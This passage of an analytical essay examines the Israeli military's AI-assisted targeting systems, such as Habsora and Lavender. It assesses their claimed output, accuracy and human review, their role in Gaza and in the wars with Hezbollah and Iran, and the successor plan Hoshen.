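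The word "target" also covers different stages of the process. Mimran was talking about what the software can suggest, and The Jerusalem Post about what the unit finds and approves. Suggestions take less work than approved targets, so software can increase their number much faster. The Jerusalem Post reports that staff could "incriminate" a new target, meaning establish its link to the enemy, in three minutes instead of 24 hours. That is 480 times as fast, yet the unit's output rose only tenfold. Once software does one step in minutes, slower steps such as checking and approval limit the unit's output. Sylvia similarly argues that cross-checking by human analysts would cancel some of the time that AI saves.

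The IDF may also have begun to pursue less important targets. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a low-level Hamas fighter whom a vague report placed near a small green and orange wall. Before 2019 nobody would have followed this up, because the chance of finding him was too small. The unit could now look for him while still searching for senior commanders. This is a gain in capability, but 100 targets that include many low-level fighters are not equivalent to 100 headquarters.

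AI was only one of the changes. The Jerusalem Post says that Israel had "astronomically more" satellites, drones and other surveillance than 20 years earlier, and that the technology would have fallen far short of its full effect without the changes in personnel. Kochavi played down the sensors in his December speech, saying the center almost didn't have to build new ones. Both accounts can be true, since the center could use sensors that the IDF had bought for other purposes.

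Staff numbers could explain a good part of the increase. Mimran's old rate was for 20 officers, and 200 people working at that rate would have produced about 18 to 37 targets in 11 days. The AI tools reportedly helped to produce 200 in May 2021, which is still 5 to 11 times as many. The calculation is rough because the headcount of 200 dates from 2023 and those soldiers did not all work on Gaza. But the result is close to Kochavi's December figure and The Jerusalem Post's, and a roughly tenfold gain seems the most believable estimate for the directorate's steady output. That gain includes the effect of better sensors and of putting everyone in one building, so AI's own share was probably smaller.

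### Accuracy and military value

None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct or how much destroying them hurt Hamas. A unit could double its count by accepting weaker evidence. The Jerusalem Post raised the possibility that speed would lead to more errors or lower standards, but reported only that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever. Neither Kochavi nor the newspaper gave an error rate.

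The IDF attacked half of the targets, but that doesn't show how many were genuine. Commanders may have left the others alone because the evidence was poor, too many civilians were nearby, aircraft were busy or the operation ended. Nor does an attack prove that a target was genuine.

There were specific reasons to doubt the software in 2021. Blaise Misztal told Brumfiel that his organisation, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, had studied the operation and found that the training data included plenty of targets but lacked examples of things that analysts had examined and rejected, because the IDF had not kept them. A program trained on few rejected examples will tend to identify targets too readily. Misztal hoped in 2023 that the IDF had fixed this. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit of some Arabic-language tools found that they failed to interpret slang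 correctly. Hamas members used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish their conversations from those of people talking about fruit.

Senior officers had trouble judging the problem because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or human sources. An analyst could open the underlying information, but one former senior official told The Washington Post he wasn't sure even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference.

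Military value is even harder to measure, because a count of targets can include a strike as a success even if the enemy later repairs the damage. After the 2021 operation, the IDF believed it had destroyed Hamas's tunnel network from the air. According to *Seek and destroy*, it had hit only some of the tunnels, and by late 2023 Hamas had repaired these and was using them again.

Heller thinks counting targets did harm. In his account, the IDF came to see victory as destroying many targets quickly, and organised intelligence as a "target factory" that supplied a "fire factory". Officers judged operations by the number and pace of strikes, and exercises focused on emptying the target bank efficiently. Heller says this left less attention for what the enemy wanted and might do next. He wrote after the failure of October 2023, which makes such a pattern easier to see, but his description fits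 the way Kochavi presented the directorate, using its rate of target production to show what AI had done for the IDF.

### "Artificial intelligence doesn't win wars"

Kochavi told Ynetnews that not all of his colleagues shared his enthusiasm for AI. About four years earlier, probably during the work on the Operational Concept for Victory, the IDF held workshops on what AI could contribute. A senior general told him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars", meaning that missiles and combat platforms do. Kochavi asked him, "So, what were you saying?" after Guardian of the Walls.

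The general had a better case than the story suggests, because although faster targeting answered his doubt about whether AI was useful, the operation did not defeat Hamas. Kochavi's 2020 preface did not count a few years of calm as victory, and by that standard Israel had hardly won. By December 2022 Kochavi seemed to have relaxed the standard. In the Gazit speech he credited the use of force, including Guardian of the Walls, with nearly two years that were among the quietest southern Israel and Gaza had known, and said Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks.

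Kochavi was much less confident about AI outside the army. In the Ynetnews interview, he said it posed "extremely grave risks" and that the release of so many tools online was largely irreversible. He wanted strict regulation, basic control mechanisms, punishment for violations, and heavy spending on public education. He worried less about a robot takeover than about AI gradually making people's decisions for them, from what they buy to whom they spend time with, without their noticing. He also said it could be extremely dangerous in the hands of people, organisations and countries with "low moral values".

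Kochavi did not apply any of this to the directorate, although an analyst who has to review a hundred recommendations a day could come to rely on the software in much the same way. He thought only global cooperation could control the technology, and the world's response to climate change gave him little hope of that.

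## What have the wars since October 2023 shown?

The IDF had planned for a war of about one month, with an optional two-week extension. According to Ynetnews' *IDF warns treasury it remains unprepared for next war*, the IDF expected to fight mainly Hezbollah, with Hamas as a secondary front, and kept limited stockpiles to match. The war that began on 7 October 2023 spread to eight fronts and lasted more than two years.

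The IDF relied on over 900 cargo aircraft and 150 ships, mostly from the United States, to restock basic equipment, but many Israeli-made weapons still ran short. The lack of a multi-year shekel budget under Tnufa may have added to the shortage. Defence officials who spoke to Ynetnews largely blamed years of cuts to defence spending as a share of the economy, though they were asking the Treasury for more money at the time.

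The length of the war does not by itself refute Tnufa's short-war theory, because the Israeli government set out to eradicate Hamas, a much larger aim than stopping its rockets, and Hamas was holding hostages. But Kochavi had wanted an army that could win outright, and the IDF was not ready when the government asked it to do so. Ynetnews reported in November 2023 that the scale of the war had surprised the targeting directorate, and that Military Intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas.

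Multi-domain combat has a somewhat better record. In *The Nagel Commission Report*, an INSS critique of a government commission on the defence budget, Ofer Shelah and two colleagues suggest that the brigade was the main fighting formation in Gaza and that multidimensional systems had made it much more capable. This is only modest evidence that the idea worked, because the suggestion is a brief aside in an article about budgets and a brigade is larger than the units Ortal had in mind.

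### Deterrence in Gaza

Kochavi had renamed the "rounds" of fighting in Gaza "days of battle", and expected each one to shift the balance in Israel's favour. In May 2023, Hayman and Kaduri judged in their INSS assessment that deterrence in Gaza had grown stronger under him. They relied mainly on the number of rockets armed groups fired from Gaza in the six months after each operation, which fell from 76 after the 2012 operation to 21 after the one in 2014, five after Guardian of the Walls in 2021 and three after a short operation in 2022. They also warned that Hamas was still arming itself and that Israel needed a long-term strategy for Gaza.

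Five months later, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Rocket counts had been a poor measure of deterrence, because Hamas had reason to hold its fire whether it was afraid or preparing a larger attack.

The IDF's own investigators concluded that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war and considered launching it as early as May 2021 (Krämer, 2025, *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*). The IDF thought Guardian of the Walls had dealt Hamas a severe blow, but Hamas was encouraged because it had won support in the region and Israel had not launched a major ground operation. This fits Ortal's warning about short deterrence operations.

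Better sensors would probably not have prevented the failure of 7 October. A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 military inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to JNS, it found that the IDF already had direct intelligence that "could and should have led to an alert". Finding targets is a different job from giving warning, so the targeting software did not fail that day. But the panel's finding supports Heller's complaint that the IDF had become better at listing Hamas's assets than at working out its intentions.

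Meir Finkel, a reserve brigadier general on the panel, places some of the responsibility on how the IDF worked under Kochavi. According to Israel National News, he argued in the IDF journal Maarachot that officers who investigated operations felt they should please the chief of staff by proving success. Finkel thinks the portrayal of Guardian of the Walls as a great success led the IDF to misjudge Hamas. The officers' motives are hard to prove, but his argument also matters for Kochavi's target figures, because the best known of them comes from the same operation.

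Kochavi had left office almost nine months before the attack. In January 2024 he said he bore responsibility for "what could have been done differently" during his tenure and called for a deep investigation, according to i24NEWS's *Former IDF chief speaks on Oct 7*. Connor's *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (2025) reported that the current chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others in November 2025.

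No state commission has examined the generals or the politicians. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) describes three years of argument over who should appoint its members. Herzi Halevi, Kochavi's successor, called the attack a preventable failure and supported a state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. On 25 November 2026 a newly elected Knesset voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading to create one. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that the bill needs three more readings and would give the commission a year to publish an interim report. An official judgement on Kochavi's years may therefore not come before late 2027.

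### Target production in wartime

The main public figures for the directorate's output come from a November 2023 Ynetnews article. The directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza, tripled its list within about four weeks, and produced an average of 150 new targets a day. The headline says over 12,000 targets were "identified", but the article says the IDF struck that many.

In early November 2023, the IDF said it had struck over 12,000 targets and identified "thousands" more, according to Business Insider. The IDF's other announcements are consistent with this count. On 1 November it reported having struck over 11,000 targets, according to Malay Mail's *Israeli army says it hit 11,000 Gaza ‘terror targets’ since war’s start* (2023), and the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) put the total at over 15,000 by 10 November.

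The figures are harder to reconcile with each other. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 4,000 targets in four weeks. If it had tripled a list of 4,000, it would have added 8,000, or nearly 300 a day. Field units may have found the rest, or the IDF may have counted repeated strikes on one place as several targets. Still, an average of 150 a day makes Kochavi's claim of 100 a day in May 2021 believable as the wartime output of the whole directorate, including its human staff.

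*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli online magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, collected strike totals for earlier operations in Gaza. Dividing each total by the length of the operation gives the average pace of strikes.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
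| Protective Edge, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| War from 7 October 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF struck more slowly in 2021, when it first used Habsora in an operation, than it had in 2008 or 2012. AI therefore can't be the only reason the pace tripled in 2023.

The IDF also kept up its strikes for longer than in 2014 or 2021, with the steady supply of targets that Tnufa's planners had wanted. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets with military value after about three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. In 2023 the strikes continued, and Brumfiel put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December.

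Some of the targets came from a broader view of what was worth striking. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. The IDF said it had damaged headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept in such places. Three sources who had helped plan or carry out such strikes in the past told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

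The speed of individual strikes is better evidence for Tnufa. Ynetnews describes a sensor that detected a Hamas anti-tank crew preparing to fire on Israeli troops. The targeting staff added more intelligence and sent precise coordinates to a nearby jet, which killed the crew. The process took six minutes, longer than the seconds some officers had imagined, but it followed the sequence that Tnufa's planners had described. Early in the war, the directorate's technologists also built an app called "Benji" that assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target. A senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that the target bank helped troops destroy 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the ground invasion. All these examples came from the IDF, which had an incentive to choose successful ones.

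### The dispute over Habsora and Lavender

+972 Magazine spoke to seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One, who had worked in the targeting directorate, compared it to a factory. The source said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another former officer said a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

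According to these sources, the targets Habsora recommended included the private homes of suspected fighters. In earlier operations the IDF had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members. One security official believed that it could now mark all of them, but his own targeting work was on earlier operations. Five sources said each file on a home included an estimate of how many civilians a strike was likely to kill. Under a general order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths.

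In April 2024 the same two publications reported on Lavender, a system that identifies people instead of buildings as targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their claims, Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was right about 90% of the time. If both numbers are correct, as many as 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. Fortune could not verify the account.

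The IDF rejects these accounts on a page last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that the database is a list of people the IDF may attack. It says that analysts may not rely on Lavender alone to identify someone as a target, and that neither tool selects targets autonomously. The IDF also says its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike, which contradicts the account of "Collateral Damage 5".

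The IDF used to describe Habsora more boldly. In a statement of 2 November 2023, quoted by +972 Magazine, it said the system allowed the use of "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That is compatible with the IDF's current account if an analyst completed every target, but the emphasis has clearly changed.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a human decision. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, even if he has hardly checked the name. Outsiders could judge the reviews much better if they knew how long one typically takes and what share of recommendations analysts reject, but the IDF gives neither figure on its page.

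Noah Sylvia became more critical between his two RUSI commentaries on the subject. In the first, he doubted how much Habsora did and wrote that military lawyers had to sign off on every target, even if there were hundreds in a day. He wrote the second, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nearly nine months into the war, after the reports on Lavender had challenged many of his assumptions. By then he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined each strike.

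He also thought the number of strikes made shallow checking more likely. The number alone is weak evidence of shallow checking. Even if the directorate had only the 200 soldiers it had in spring 2023, and produced 150 new targets a day, they could have spent more than one person's working day on each target. The testimony about 20-second reviews is much stronger evidence, although it concerns Lavender and comes from anonymous officers.

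Sylvia's second commentary explains how similar software could protect civilians or endanger them. A program can estimate how likely a person is to be a militant, but the army chooses how high the estimate must be before it attacks. A high threshold, with confirmation from other sources, would reduce mistakes, while a low one could make a campaign practically indiscriminate. The army can also study the results of its strikes and use them to correct the program. Sylvia saw no sign that the IDF was doing this, and +972 Magazine reported that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Sylvia concluded that the IDF had used AI to speed up and expand its targeting instead of making it more accurate.

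Neither commentary blames the software for the deaths. Sylvia cites the reported limits on civilian deaths, 15 to 20 for a junior militant and over 100 for a senior commander, which commanders would have set with or without AI. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites a United Nations count of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed, including more than 18,000 children. That count covers the whole war and doesn't separate out deaths in strikes that began with a recommendation from Habsora or Lavender.

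### Hezbollah and Iran

The IDF did much better against Hezbollah, the enemy it had prepared to fight first. Between August and December 2024, Israel detonated pagers carried by Hezbollah members, killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and carried out a major air campaign and a large ground operation in Lebanon. Shelah and his colleagues write in their INSS article that these events fundamentally changed the security situation there.

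Tnufa probably helped, because it had given the air force more bombs and faster links to intelligence. But the pager attack was a covert operation that depended little on a networked army, and the three INSS researchers do not mention AI in their summary of the campaign. The success was also incomplete. In late 2025, an Israeli official told Ynetnews that there were still daily attacks in Lebanon.

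In June 2025 Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran, much closer to the length Tnufa's planners had in mind. But by March 2026 Israel was at war with Iran again, this time alongside the United States. The calm after the first war lasted less than a year, well short of what Kochavi counted as victory.

Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that the directorate's list of targets grew by hundreds of percent between the two wars. Hundreds of staff worked in teams, each of which drew analysts from several intelligence units and covered one category of target, such as missile stockpiles or senior officials. Some of the growth came from adding sites that had not interested the IDF in June 2025, including those of Iran's internal security forces. Iran had also moved headquarters and missiles, so some new entries must have replaced old ones.

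During the fighting, the IDF struck dozens of targets it had not listed beforehand. It controlled the air over Tehran, so surveillance aircraft could fly alongside the strike aircraft and keep finding new targets. This is probably the clearest public example of Tnufa's central idea working over a long distance.

Ynetnews credits the analysts, the surveillance aircraft, control of the air and intelligence-sharing with the United States, and does not mention AI. Israel may well have used AI, but after the reports on Lavender the IDF had good reason to talk about it less. Even in Gaza in 2023, when the IDF was advertising its AI, the senior official who spoke to The Jerusalem Post credited both the software and hundreds of intelligence officers.

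### Hoshen, the successor plan

In early 2026, Zamir presented the next multi-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. He named it Hoshen, after the high priest's breastplate, whose 12 stones stand for the plan's 12 themes. Levaton's *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* reports that political leaders told the IDF to plan on NIS 350 billion over the coming decade, an average of NIS 35 billion a year. In 2020, the IDF had called an extra NIS 4 billion a year reasonable, but the two sums may not cover the same things.

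Hoshen keeps much of Tnufa, including the view of Iran as the central enemy and the goal of ground forces that fight in several domains at once. AI is more prominent than it was in Tnufa's public texts. JNS's *IDF chief preparing multi-year plan that marks major shift* lists digital systems, information and AI as one theme, and robotics and autonomy as another. It describes AI as a "central accelerator" of the IDF's capabilities.

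The priorities have changed more than the technology. Hoshen's first theme is the treatment and pay of conscripts, career soldiers and reservists, whereas Kochavi had put "cannons before socks". Other themes include preparing for surprise wars on every front, repairing worn-out equipment, building new stocks of ammunition, and continuing to operate under fire. The plan also calls for stronger border defences and a rapid response to an attack on any border at any time.

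The IDF is also growing, whereas under Tnufa it closed tank units. In November 2026 it said it would keep more than twice as many battalions as it had before October 2023, even as it reduced its current deployments, according to Sky News Arabia's *خطة عسكرية إسرائيلية جديدة لعام 2027.. ما تفاصيلها؟* (2026).

Money remains a problem. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF plans massive buildup, including aircraft, weapons following budget increase* reported on a NIS 130 billion programme that included aircraft, armoured vehicles and munitions factories. In August, Zamir told his generals that the IDF had to plan at least three years ahead and adjust its budgets accordingly (The Jerusalem Post, *Eyal Zamir holds meeting with General Staff Forum on building IDF*). The same month, he complained of "empty coffers" in a dispute with the Treasury (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘We’re dealing with empty coffers’*).
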